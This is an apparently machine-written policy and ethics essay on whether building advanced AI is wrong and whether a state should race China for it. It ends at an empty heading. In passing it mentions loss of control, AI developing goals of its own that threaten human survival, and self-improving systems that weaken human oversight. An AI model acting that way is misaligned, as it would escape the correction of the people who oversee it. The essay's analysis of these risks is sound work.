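# Is it wrong to build advanced AI, and should a state build it before its rivals?

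## The decision and the argument for building first

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of getting computers to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Its leading products are models, which are programs that developers train on enormous quantities of text, code and images, using specialised chips in large data centres. Trained models can write, calculate, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Progress has been fast. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Governments therefore face a moral and strategic decision about whether anyone ought to build much more capable AI and, if so, whether a state should try to have it before its rivals do.

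Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though some set a higher bar for that term. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves it for systems at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is roughly the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

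Politicians use the word "superintelligence" loosely. In September 2026 the White House said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to speak of "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that Trump and his officials use the term for AI in general. An official who promises to win at superintelligence may mean only better software and more data centres.

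### How a state pursues something that companies build

Private companies build the most capable systems. In the United States the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For China, *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours lists the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Large corporations finance today's attempts at superintelligence. People often compare these attempts to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but the US government ran and paid for that project, at a cost that Hendrycks and colleagues put at 0.4% of GDP.

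A state can still pursue advanced AI in many ways. It can fund research and award defence contracts, which give developers revenue and a reason to build for military use. It can speed up permits for power stations and grid connections, because data centres use a lot of electricity. It can pay for chip factories at home, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend because so much of the world's AI chip production depends on Taiwan. It can hold a rival back with export controls, as the United States does by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. It can also decline to regulate. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports.

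The most direct way for a state to build first is through a national project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But a government can do far less and still compete. Cheap electricity, favourable contracts and an absence of rules can together amount to a policy of building first, even if no minister has decided on one.

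### The argument in five premises

People seldom state the case for building first in full. In its everyday form, which 80,000 Hours reports in order to question it, the United States cannot afford to slow down because China will not, and if only one of them slows, an authoritarian government could end up building the most powerful technology in history. Written out with the missing steps, the argument runs:

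1. Building advanced AI is not wrong in itself.
2. Someone will build it, whatever we do.
3. The first builder gains a large and lasting advantage.
4. A rival's victory would be worse than ours.
5. Racing adds less danger than losing.

Therefore our state should build advanced AI before its rivals do.

A race here is a competition in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will finish first. A first-mover advantage is whatever a state gains by having a capability before others, beyond the capability itself. Its extreme form is a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, superintelligence would speed up every later military invention, so its sole owner might gain new weapons faster than others could counter them. The main danger that racing adds is loss of control, in which people can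 no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their aims.

Removing the premises one at a time shows that the conclusion needs all five. If building advanced AI were wrong in itself, as nearly everyone now thinks slavery is, neither the size of the prize nor a rival's willingness to build it would make it permissible for a state to do so. Suppose instead that building is permissible but nobody else would do it if the state held back, either because they could not or because they would stop too. The state might still have good reasons to build, such as new medicines, but it would have no reason to hurry.

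How much a state gains by being first matters just as much. If being first brings only a few months of somewhat better software before everyone has it, a state loses little by coming second. Bauschard (2026) challenges the argument on this point in *The Race to What?*, asking which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long.

The argument for building first also assumes that a rival's victory would be worse than the state's own. The self-interested version requires only that it be worse for the state's citizens, which most governments will grant without much thought. The moral version requires that it be worse for the world, which is a much larger claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the two and examine the self-interested version because it assumes less.

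Advocates of building first most often leave out the comparison between the risk that racing adds and the risk of losing. Suppose, for illustration, that without racing there is a 40% chance that a rival finishes first and a 10% chance of losing control of AI, and that racing changes these figures to 30% and 15%. Racing then lowers the chance of a rival's victory by ten percentage points and raises the chance of losing control by five, so it is worth doing only if a rival's victory is more than half as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks loss of control might mean human extinction will find that condition very demanding, while someone who expects the damage to be limited and reversible may find it easy to meet.

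The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubt about each one adds up. A person who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all five together a chance of about 33%. Finding each premise plausible is therefore a poor reason for confidence in the conclusion. This does not refute the argument, because the premises are not really independent (a bigger prize, for instance, tempts every side to take more risks) and a state may sensibly act on a one-in-three possibility when enough is at stake.

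The usual mistake is to go from one premise straight to the conclusion. "China will not stop, so we must go faster" moves from the claim that someone will build AI to a policy of racing, and skips the premises in between. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Sacks gives the length of the lead, which is the time by which one side's best systems are ahead of the other's, but he assumes that each month is worth having. Critics make a similar mistake when they refute one premise and conclude that nobody may build advanced AI. If the argument fails, a state loses one reason for building first, but that doesn't settle whether it may build at all.

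### Five options

A state has at least five options, not only racing or giving up, and each depends on a condition that may not hold.

| Option | What the state does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Speeds up its own development, refuses limits that would slow it, and holds rivals back where it can | Finishing first and keeping control of the result |
| Slow down while ahead | Spends part of its lead on making its systems safer, and keeps the rest | A lead long enough to spend |
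| Wait and follow | Lets another state go first, then copies, buys or adapts what works | A leader whose methods spread, and who does not use its position to shut others out |
| Agree on limits | Accepts limits on AI development on condition that rivals accept them too | Some way of checking that the other side complies |
| Deter or sabotage | Threatens to disable a rival's most dangerous project, or actually does so | Finding the project in time, without starting a war |

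Each option has advocates or examples. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, wants Americans to pull further ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, usually while trying to keep a lead. Chinese companies show what following can achieve, whatever their government intends. They save effort by following the American leaders, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls "drafting", a term from cycling. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

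Mutual restraint means limits that rivals accept together. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard for an international deal. He wants it to resume slowly only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers can already threaten one another's AI projects with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that this threat could deter any of them from trying to dominate the rest.

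As Lifland's plan shows, a state can combine the options or take them in turn. Chip controls fit with nearly all of them, because they help a state that is racing and lengthen the lead of one that wants to slow down. A state's options depend on its position. Only the leader can slow down while ahead, and a country without frontier developers or large supplies of chips cannot seriously race, though it can follow and press for limits. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, worries that such countries will have little say over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a contest between themselves.

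### Wrong in itself, wrong all things considered, and unwise

"The state should not do this" can express three separate objections to any of these options, and people arguing about AI often switch between them.

An act is wrong in itself when it is wrong because of the kind of act it is, whatever its consequences or circumstances. Many people think torture is wrong in this way, however much the prisoner knows. An act is wrong all things considered when the reasons against it outweigh the reasons for it, taking into account its purpose, its manner and its effects on everyone. Damming a river is not wrong in itself, but it is wrong all things considered to build the dam above a town on rock that the engineers expect to give way. An act is unwise for the state when it serves the state's own interests badly. Britain and France did nothing wrong in building Concorde, but they spent a great deal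 of public money on an airliner that only their national carriers bought.

A state can also gain from doing something wrong, such as seizing a weak neighbour's oilfield. So even a sound argument that racing serves the national interest doesn't settle whether racing is right, particularly when people in other countries, who had no vote, would share the risk.

What would make someone drop an objection to building advanced AI shows which kind of objection it is. Someone who would drop it if the safeguards were good enough thinks building AI is wrong all things considered. Someone who would drop it if the project were less expensive or more likely to succeed thinks building AI is imprudent. Someone who would keep it whatever the facts were thinks building AI is wrong in itself. By this test, Amodei does not think building advanced AI is wrong in itself, because he holds that the size of the risk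 depends heavily on how people build and govern it. He also does not think it is right in all circumstances, since he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

When a reply doesn't address the concern raised, it is a sign that two people have confused these questions. For example, one says that the systems are too dangerous to build at this speed, and the other answers that AI is only a tool. That may be true, but it responds to a claim about what kind of act building AI is, not to the worry about risk.

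### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The US government leans towards speed. Kumari reports that Trump has argued against slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". When he and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two of the leading American developers now ask for more restraint than their government does. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive,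 Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay in training and called for guardrails. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and also proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. The company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Lifland thinks Anthropic's steps fall well short, and Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Recent estimates put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Sacks sees that as a reason to hurry, while ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down and probably still stay in front.

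## Is building advanced AI wrong in itself?

The argument that a state should build advanced AI before its rivals do starts from the claim that building it is not wrong in itself. Many people accept this claim because they think of AI as a tool and believe that tools are neutral.

Moral neutrality here means that building a technology is neither right nor wrong in itself, and that its morality depends on the purpose, manner and effects of building it. People often defend this view with the stronger claim that things made for a purpose carry no values, and only their users have any. That claim is probably false, but the view about building doesn't depend on it. The view stands up well to most objections to advanced AI, though a few objections to superintelligence are harder to dismiss.

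### Can an object carry values?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, defends the strong form of neutrality, which holds that artefacts carry no values at all. According to Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt argues that if artefacts carried values in any interesting sense, people could find those values by examining the artefacts. Because they cannot, he concludes that artefacts either carry no values or carry them only in the trivial sense that everything people decide reflects what they care about.

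Pitt's main example comes from an opponent, the political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner argued that the New York planner Robert Moses made the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses so that Black residents who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. Pitt asks where anyone can see the racism in the blueprint. The drawing gives the bridge's height alongside other measurements, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks any of them as a human value. He also asks whose values a university football stadium would carry, since the president sees prestige in it, the players a career, and the students everything good about their university.

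Outside philosophy, the strong form is close to common sense. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky that technology is like a hammer, which can be used to build a house or crush a skull. Iba (2014), in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, says critics of technology should object only to what humans do with it.

Miller replies that people can often find an artefact's values by asking why it has the features it has. Some city benches, for example, have high bars between the seats to stop homeless people from lying down. On his account, an artefact embodies a value if its function serves that value, if the function needs certain physical features, and if nothing else would reasonably justify those features. He takes another example from the philosopher Eric Katz, the furnaces in Nazi death camps, whose design no innocent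 purpose explains. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and no way to keep one person's ashes apart from another's, because no mourners would come for them.

Miller also denies that such values are trivial, because physical structures can outlast the public opinion of their time. Moses's bridges continued to block buses even after American attitudes to segregation had changed enormously.

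Historians dispute Winner's account of Moses, and Heyndels finds fault with parts of Miller's reply, but neither point saves Pitt's claim that artefacts *cannot* carry values. As Heyndels observes, even an imaginary racist bridge would count against that claim. Pitt's challenge looks hard only because he describes a bridge as bricks, stones and pavement. That description omits the purpose people made it for, which is what makes it a bridge. Investigators can discover that purpose, much as biologists find out what an organ does, and it may be decent or vile.

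Critics of neutrality often quote the historian Melvin Kranzberg, whose first law (1986) is that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. Kranzberg meant that a technology has effects its makers never planned, and that these differ from place to place. The insecticide DDT harmed wildlife in rich countries and saved many Indians from malaria. This is a good reason to reject the strong form of neutrality, but it doesn't support the view that building a technology can be wrong whatever the circumstances, since on Kranzberg's account a technology's effects depend mostly on the circumstances.

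### From bridges to AI models

Pitt's critics show that some objects carry values, but someone who thinks building advanced AI is wrong in itself has to show that every possible version of it carries bad ones. According to Miller, Winner allowed that a value may belong to a whole type of technology or only to particular examples of it. For example, if Moses built racist bridges, engineers should build higher ones rather than give up building bridges. An artefact can also carry a good value. Philosophers often cite the sea dike, which people build for safety.

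The features that let an AI model reason, write and calculate serve medicine, law, engineering and much else. These uses justify the features without any harmful purpose, so advanced AI as a type does not meet Miller's rule. That doesn't prove it neutral, because an artefact might carry a value in some way the rule misses. Particular systems could easily meet the rule. If a security ministry trained a model only to pick out likely dissidents from recorded phone calls, the model would embody repression by Miller's rule. Training that makes a model refuse to help with a biological weapon would embody concern for safety under the same rule.

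Miller thinks some things must not be built even in an emergency. He imagines that most people have turned into flesh-eating zombies and that the survivors are considering death camps to get rid of them. If such camps are evil by design, he argues, the survivors must not build them, however desperate they are. If advanced AI were also evil by design, no rival's progress could excuse building it. But a death camp has one function and advanced AI would have thousands, so the comparison fails to show that advanced AI is evil by design.

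Developers choose the examples a model learns from, the requests it refuses and the people whose instructions it puts first. These decisions express the developers' values, as Northeastern University points out about software generally. Developers can also build in values without intending to. Miller recalls an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's, which suggests that its makers had pictured white customers. A developer who calls a model a neutral tool therefore has a poor excuse for what it does. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, made a similar excuse at Nuremberg, where he claimed to have been concerned only with the technical side of buildings. He later admitted that he had exploited technicians' "blind devotion" to their tasks.

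### Judging the project instead of the technology

In its weak form, neutrality means that building advanced AI is permissible in itself, and that purpose, care and effects settle whether a given project is right. (Heyndels uses "weak" for a different view, that artefacts carry conflicting values which cancel out, and he doubts that anyone could do the sum.)

The main argument for the weak form is that a general-purpose technology has too many uses to be judged right or wrong as a whole. Electricity powers both hospital incubators and prison camp fences. The process for taking nitrogen from the air is used to make both fertiliser and explosives. Even under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon generally depends on its owner's purpose, and states may make small amounts of nerve agent to test protective equipment.

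Technology as a whole also has a good record. In *Science, Technology, and Value*, Schmidtz credits it with adding decades to life expectancy and making humanity thousands of times more productive. He thinks people have overwhelming reason to approve of technological progress, though not exactly to trust it, since they could have blown themselves up in 1962.

The comparison with electricity and chemistry proves less than it seems to, because a technology can have many uses and still make some of them much easier than others. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* argues that guns are much more biased towards killing than pillows, even though people have smothered relatives with pillows. People can also object to a product without objecting to the field it came from, as with nerve gas and chemistry. The physicists who in 1949 called the hydrogen bomb evil "in any light" did not object to physics.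 Similarly, someone can accept that AI resembles chemistry and still think superintelligence is a product nobody should make.

A bigger difference is that electricity has no aims. According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the view that technology is neutral is seductive because there has nearly always been a human behind it to praise or blame. That view could stop being true of a technology that developed its own preferences and acted on them. The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) holds that only persons are moral agents in the full sense and that AI is "a tool, not a person", but it admits that people may find AI harder to control as models learn more independently. Even if an AI could be an agent, making a new agent isn't wrong in itself, since parents do it all the time. But parents take on duties that toolmakers don't, and a developer whose systems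 pursued their own aims would have heavy duties too.

Amodei offers a version of the weak form specific to AI. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on developers' choices, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In his view, whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and test. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

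If the danger depends that much on how carefully AI is built, it makes sense to judge each project by how its developers behave. But Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and although careful developers could make it safe, the actual ones may not. His co-founder Chris Olah came close to saying so at the Vatican in May 2026. According to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), Olah said that AI developers work under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he named commercial concerns, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. Amodei's argument also addresses only risk, so it does not answer people who would object to superintelligence even if it carried none.

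### A test for objections

Someone who thinks building advanced AI is wrong in itself should object even to a system that is safe (people can still correct or stop it), benefits everyone, and harms no mind within it. An objection that disappears under these conditions depends on their not being met. It may still be a very good objection, since nobody has shown that they hold.

Most public objections to superintelligence would disappear if it were safe and a handful of companies did not keep all the gains. Developers would no longer be imposing a serious risk on people who never agreed to it. Even supporters of the proposed ban on superintelligence want it to last only until there is broad scientific agreement that the technology is safe and the public wants it. Objections about created minds, God and self-government are more likely to support the claim that superintelligence is wrong in itself.

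### Minds made for use

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Stones have none, people have it in full, and most people think dogs have some. Nobody knows whether an advanced AI system could have any, because there is no agreed account of what gives rise to experience. If one had moral status, its developers would be creating such a being for sale, running thousands of copies of it, altering what it wants and deleting the versions that disappointed them.

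In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, arguing that such research could cause a vast amount of new suffering. This objection does not apply in the imagined case, where no mind comes to harm. Metzinger's end date suggests that he, too, was thinking of conditions that might change.

Servitude is harder to deal with. Suppose the system enjoys its work because its developers designed it to. Some people would still think it badly wrong to manufacture a mind that wants whatever its owner wants, as they would if a breeder could produce cheerful human servants. That objection survives the test. Greater safety may even make it worse, because a system that never resists correction is just the sort of servant they have in mind. Yet the wrong here lies in the ownership. The objection would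 lapse if the system had no experiences, or if it had them and was free to refuse the work. It therefore condemns a way of treating AI systems that have moral status, and leaves alone those that have none. (A complaint that the system never agreed to exist would prove too much, because no child did either.)

Neither worry arises on the Vatican's account. It holds that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy, because emotions involve a person's whole way of relating to the world, with the body in a central role. Many people outside the Church will not share this theory of what a person is. It also doesn't fully answer the worries, since a creature might be incapable of empathy and still feel pain. A government that cannot settle the question could at least ask developers to look for signs of experience before they run millions of copies of a system.

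### A role that belongs to God

Some religious people think that building an intellect greater than the human one usurps the role of the creator. The Catholic Church has not taken this view in its main statements on AI. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican encourages science and technology as part of humanity's "collaboration" with God in perfecting creation, as Aleteia's *Vatican offices release note on AI* (2025) reports. The Vatican wants people to judge each application by its ends, its means and the vision behind it.

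The Vatican warns against "creating a substitute for God", according to the Catholic magazine America. In a paragraph reprinted in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), the Vatican calls AI "a creation of human hands" to which people must never ascribe undue worth, and it quotes the Book of Wisdom on men who worship objects they have made. The sin in that passage is idolatry, which people commit by worshipping an object, so the passage does not forbid making one.

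Pope Leo XIV went further in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, which he presented on 25 May 2026. He wants the world to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition that he finds in business as well as in war, and he thinks regulation alone is not enough. But he wrote that disarming "does not mean renouncing technology", and at the launch he said that "we must build", Religion News Service reports. The encyclical gives states more reason to avoid racing for AI than to avoid building it.

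A believer can still hold the stricter view that building an artificial intellect usurps God's role, however safe the intellect is. They would need to explain why this crosses a line that heart transplants and new breeds of wheat do not. Even a good explanation would persuade mainly people who share their faith, so it would be a weak basis for the laws of a country with many faiths.

A secular version of this objection is that people lose their dignity once something cleverer than they are exists. Leo has a good answer, which is that dignity does not depend on a person's abilities, so a machine with greater abilities takes none of it away. The loss of work is a more serious concern. The Vatican regards work as part of the meaning of life as well as a way to earn a living, and it does not want technology to replace more and more of it. Sharing the money would not meet that concern. But the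 concern is whether people use AI to assist workers or to replace them, and a society could in principle own very capable systems and still keep some work for people.

### Self-government

The strongest objection to neutrality is political. Suppose a superintelligence gives better advice than any minister, judge or voter on every public question, and people can switch it off whenever they like. They never do, because things have gone worse each time someone overruled it. After thirty years, parliament still meets and votes, but it approves whatever the system recommends. The system is safe, everyone is richer and no mind has suffered. Many people would still think the citizens had given up something they should have kept. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in 1861 against rule by a perfectly good despot, saying that people who never decide anything lose the capacity to decide.

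This objection passes the test as it stands. But the test needs one more condition, that people keep making the decisions that matter, to show whether the objection applies to building superintelligence or only to deferring to it. The Vatican asks for something like this when it insists that human decision-makers keep ultimate responsibility for any decision in which they use AI. If adding this condition removes the objection, then the objection was about the conditions under which superintelligence is built, though this condition is political and engineers cannot meet it alone.

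Some people will answer that nobody can meet these conditions. Winner also argued that certain technologies require a particular political order. He thought an atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command, whatever the constitution of the country that owns it. Perhaps superintelligence similarly requires an order in which nobody can overrule either the system or its owners. Leo already worries that small, influential groups can use AI to steer democratic processes. If Winner's argument applies, nobody can build superintelligence and remain self-governing. The objection would still be conditional, but a state should then treat it as absolute, because no way of building superintelligence would meet the condition.

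Whether superintelligence is like the bomb is an open factual question. A nuclear arsenal needs a short chain of command partly because a single unauthorised launch could destroy a city. An AI system that runs a country's air defences might need one too, but it isn't obvious that a system that designs drugs would. To answer the objection, a government would have to say which decisions it intends humans to keep making, and how citizens could tell if their representatives had stopped making them.

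### What "not wrong in itself" permits

The first premise of the argument for building first therefore looks sound for advanced AI. It is less secure for superintelligence, mainly because of the doubt about self-government. But even where the premise is sound, it is not enough to justify a particular project. Surgery is not wrong in itself either, but an untrained man who operates in a kitchen on a patient who could safely wait a month would still have to defend the operation, his competence and the timing.

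People who successfully argue that artefacts are neutral tend to conclude too quickly that because building advanced AI is not wrong in itself, it is permissible now, at this speed. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* describes a version of this mistake, in which people reason that nobody should stop the creation of new artefacts because users are to blame for any harm. That does not follow even if artefacts are neutral. If only purposes and effects matter morally, then someone who builds a thing while expecting others to misuse it needs a justification, and the thing's neutrality does not provide one.

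Under the weak form, nothing about the technology settles whether a state should build it. A state that accepts this form therefore has to explain what its programme is for, what results would make it stop, who would suffer if the programme went wrong, and what it would lose by waiting three years. Amodei can consistently favour both building and pacing, because building can be permissible without being permissible at full speed.

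A programme's defenders show signs of the slide when they cannot name any result that would make them delay, or when critics ask only for another six months of testing and the defenders challenge them to prove that AI is evil.

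## Would someone else build it anyway, and does that matter?

Even if building advanced AI is not wrong in itself, a state has a reason to hurry only if someone else would build it otherwise. "If we don't, they will" is a prediction that a rival would build advanced AI even if the state held back. People also use it as an excuse, arguing that the state does nothing wrong by building, because someone else would do it anyway. This is called the replaceability argument, and it can fail even if the prediction is true. For example, buying a stolen bicycle is wrong even if another buyer was waiting.

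Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage to very powerful AI "inevitable" and argues that if companies in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. In 2021 an American commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, declared that "we must win" the AI competition with China, as Xue and Guo recount in *AI Cold War with China?* For the United States, the forecast that someone else would build advanced AI anyway is mostly a claim about what China would do.

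### Signs of a race

People who say that China is racing may mean only that its companies develop AI, which nobody doubts. Or they may mean that China is trying to build advanced AI before anyone else, which requires more evidence. The argument for building first depends on a still stronger claim, that China would carry on even if the United States stopped.

The relevant evidence is what a country spends on compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on), how firmly its government directs the work, how much it keeps secret, and what its leaders say they want.

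China looks like a distant second in AI spending. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan's testimony to a committee of Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Economists estimate that Chinese state-guided funds also put more than $184 billion into the country's AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of a New York Times report. But private American funding for AI was $285 billion in 2025 alone.

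A rival's low spending is better evidence of its capacity than of its intentions. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and Chinese factories cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, so they make advanced chips on older equipment, which raises the cost and leaves more of them defective. A Chinese company that wanted to spend as much as Microsoft would struggle to buy enough chips.

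The Chinese government's main AI policy promotes the use of AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as "AI Plus", sets targets for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials are to promote AI in crop breeding, elder care, factories and government paperwork. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI at all. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes them as intent on uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

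The five-year plan that China's legislature passed in March 2026 is harder to interpret. It promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). It also commits the government to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

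*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an internet forum, points out that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* takes the brief and careful wording as a sign that near-term applications still come first. Readers of the forum post disagreed about whether the phrase means AGI, since the Chinese words can also mean "general-purpose" AI and have appeared in official plans since 2017. One replied that a five-year plan carries more weight than those earlier documents because criteria for promotion usually follow it. Even a brief mention could therefore matter a good deal to officials who want to be promoted.

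Secrecy can reveal a race too. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. Today many Chinese AI companies publish detailed technical reports and release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the leading American companies mostly keep their models closed. By Flyorov's test, the United States looks more likely than China to be hiding something. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, explains China's openness as a strategy to gain influence by getting other countries to adopt its cheap models. Flyorov's test would miss a programme that a government had hidden from the start, but a hidden attempt at advanced AI would need a vast number of chips, and China is short of them.

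The best evidence that anyone in China is racing to build advanced AI comes from Chinese companies. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in February 2025 that AGI was now the company's primary objective (Fortune, 2025). That September, he said that AGI was certain and that superintelligence was the next stage (ChinaTalk, 2025). His roadmap ends with systems that improve themselves (TechNode, 2025).

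Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has gone further. Its co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Tang considers it a critical path to AGI but warns of new risks for human oversight, as Li reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026). Other Chinese developers are trying to catch up with Anthropic on the same technique, according to Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026).

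Companies that need investors have a strong incentive to talk like this. They may also mean less by it than Americans assume. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they are pursuing a very valuable product but do not expect it to determine who dominates the world.

### Two readings of China

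On one reading, China is developing AI as fast as its chips allow. In September 2026 its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, Mint reports. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find software security flaws automatically, the Chinese government was alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match it. In August Zhipu claimed it had. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the government has also dismissed American calls to slow down, and that Chinese companies keep narrowing the gap with American models. The argument is that China therefore would not stop just because the United States did.

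On the other reading, China is mostly trying to spread AI through its economy and avoid falling too far behind, and much of what looks like racing is a reaction to the United States. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) blames American policymakers for starting the race. They came to believe that whoever reached AGI first would hold a decisive advantage, and in October 2022 they began cutting China off from advanced chips. The essay describes the arms race that followed as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

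Some people who warned about China also stood to gain. Alexandr Wang, then head of the contractor Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His company won lucrative contracts from the Department of Defense. Wang's self-interest doesn't make his claim false, but the claim is hard to reconcile with Chan's figures.

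American policy sped up China's efforts in chips and AI, but China already had the ambition, so the claim that the United States began the race is only half right. Chan agrees that the American chip controls of October 2022 shocked the Chinese government into a drive for self-sufficiency, which he compares to the Manhattan Project. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia had held 90% or more of it before 2023. But China had set out in 2014 to become a world leader in chips by 2030, and it published a national AI plan in 2017.

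Americans also tend to overrate what China has already done. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and a few examples for the whole picture. For instance, they point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare electricity can't make up for missing chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, though Americans point to the prominent ones who have gone home to China.

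Several Chinese companies want to build advanced AI and would probably keep trying if the American companies stopped. The Chinese government backs them, mainly to strengthen its economy and become independent of American suppliers, but it has not published anything resembling a crash programme for superintelligence. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether it would start one if the United States held back, or whether it would be relieved. Three days before Trump and Xi met in November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, some readers think the article expressed only the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down. Still, leaders who took the warning seriously would have a reason to stop that is unrelated to the United States.

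Someone will probably build advanced AI in the long run, but this is much less certain for the next few years. The claim that someone will build it whatever we do is almost certainly false, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers can only do this if the stronger model already exists.

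A government that wants a firmer forecast should decide in advance what would change its mind. It would be alarming if the Chinese state took chips from other companies and gave them to one laboratory, if the leading companies stopped publishing their models and methods, or if well-known researchers disappeared from conferences. It would be reassuring if China kept sending scarce chips to hospitals and factories while its best laboratories had too few.

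### The German bomb and the missile gap

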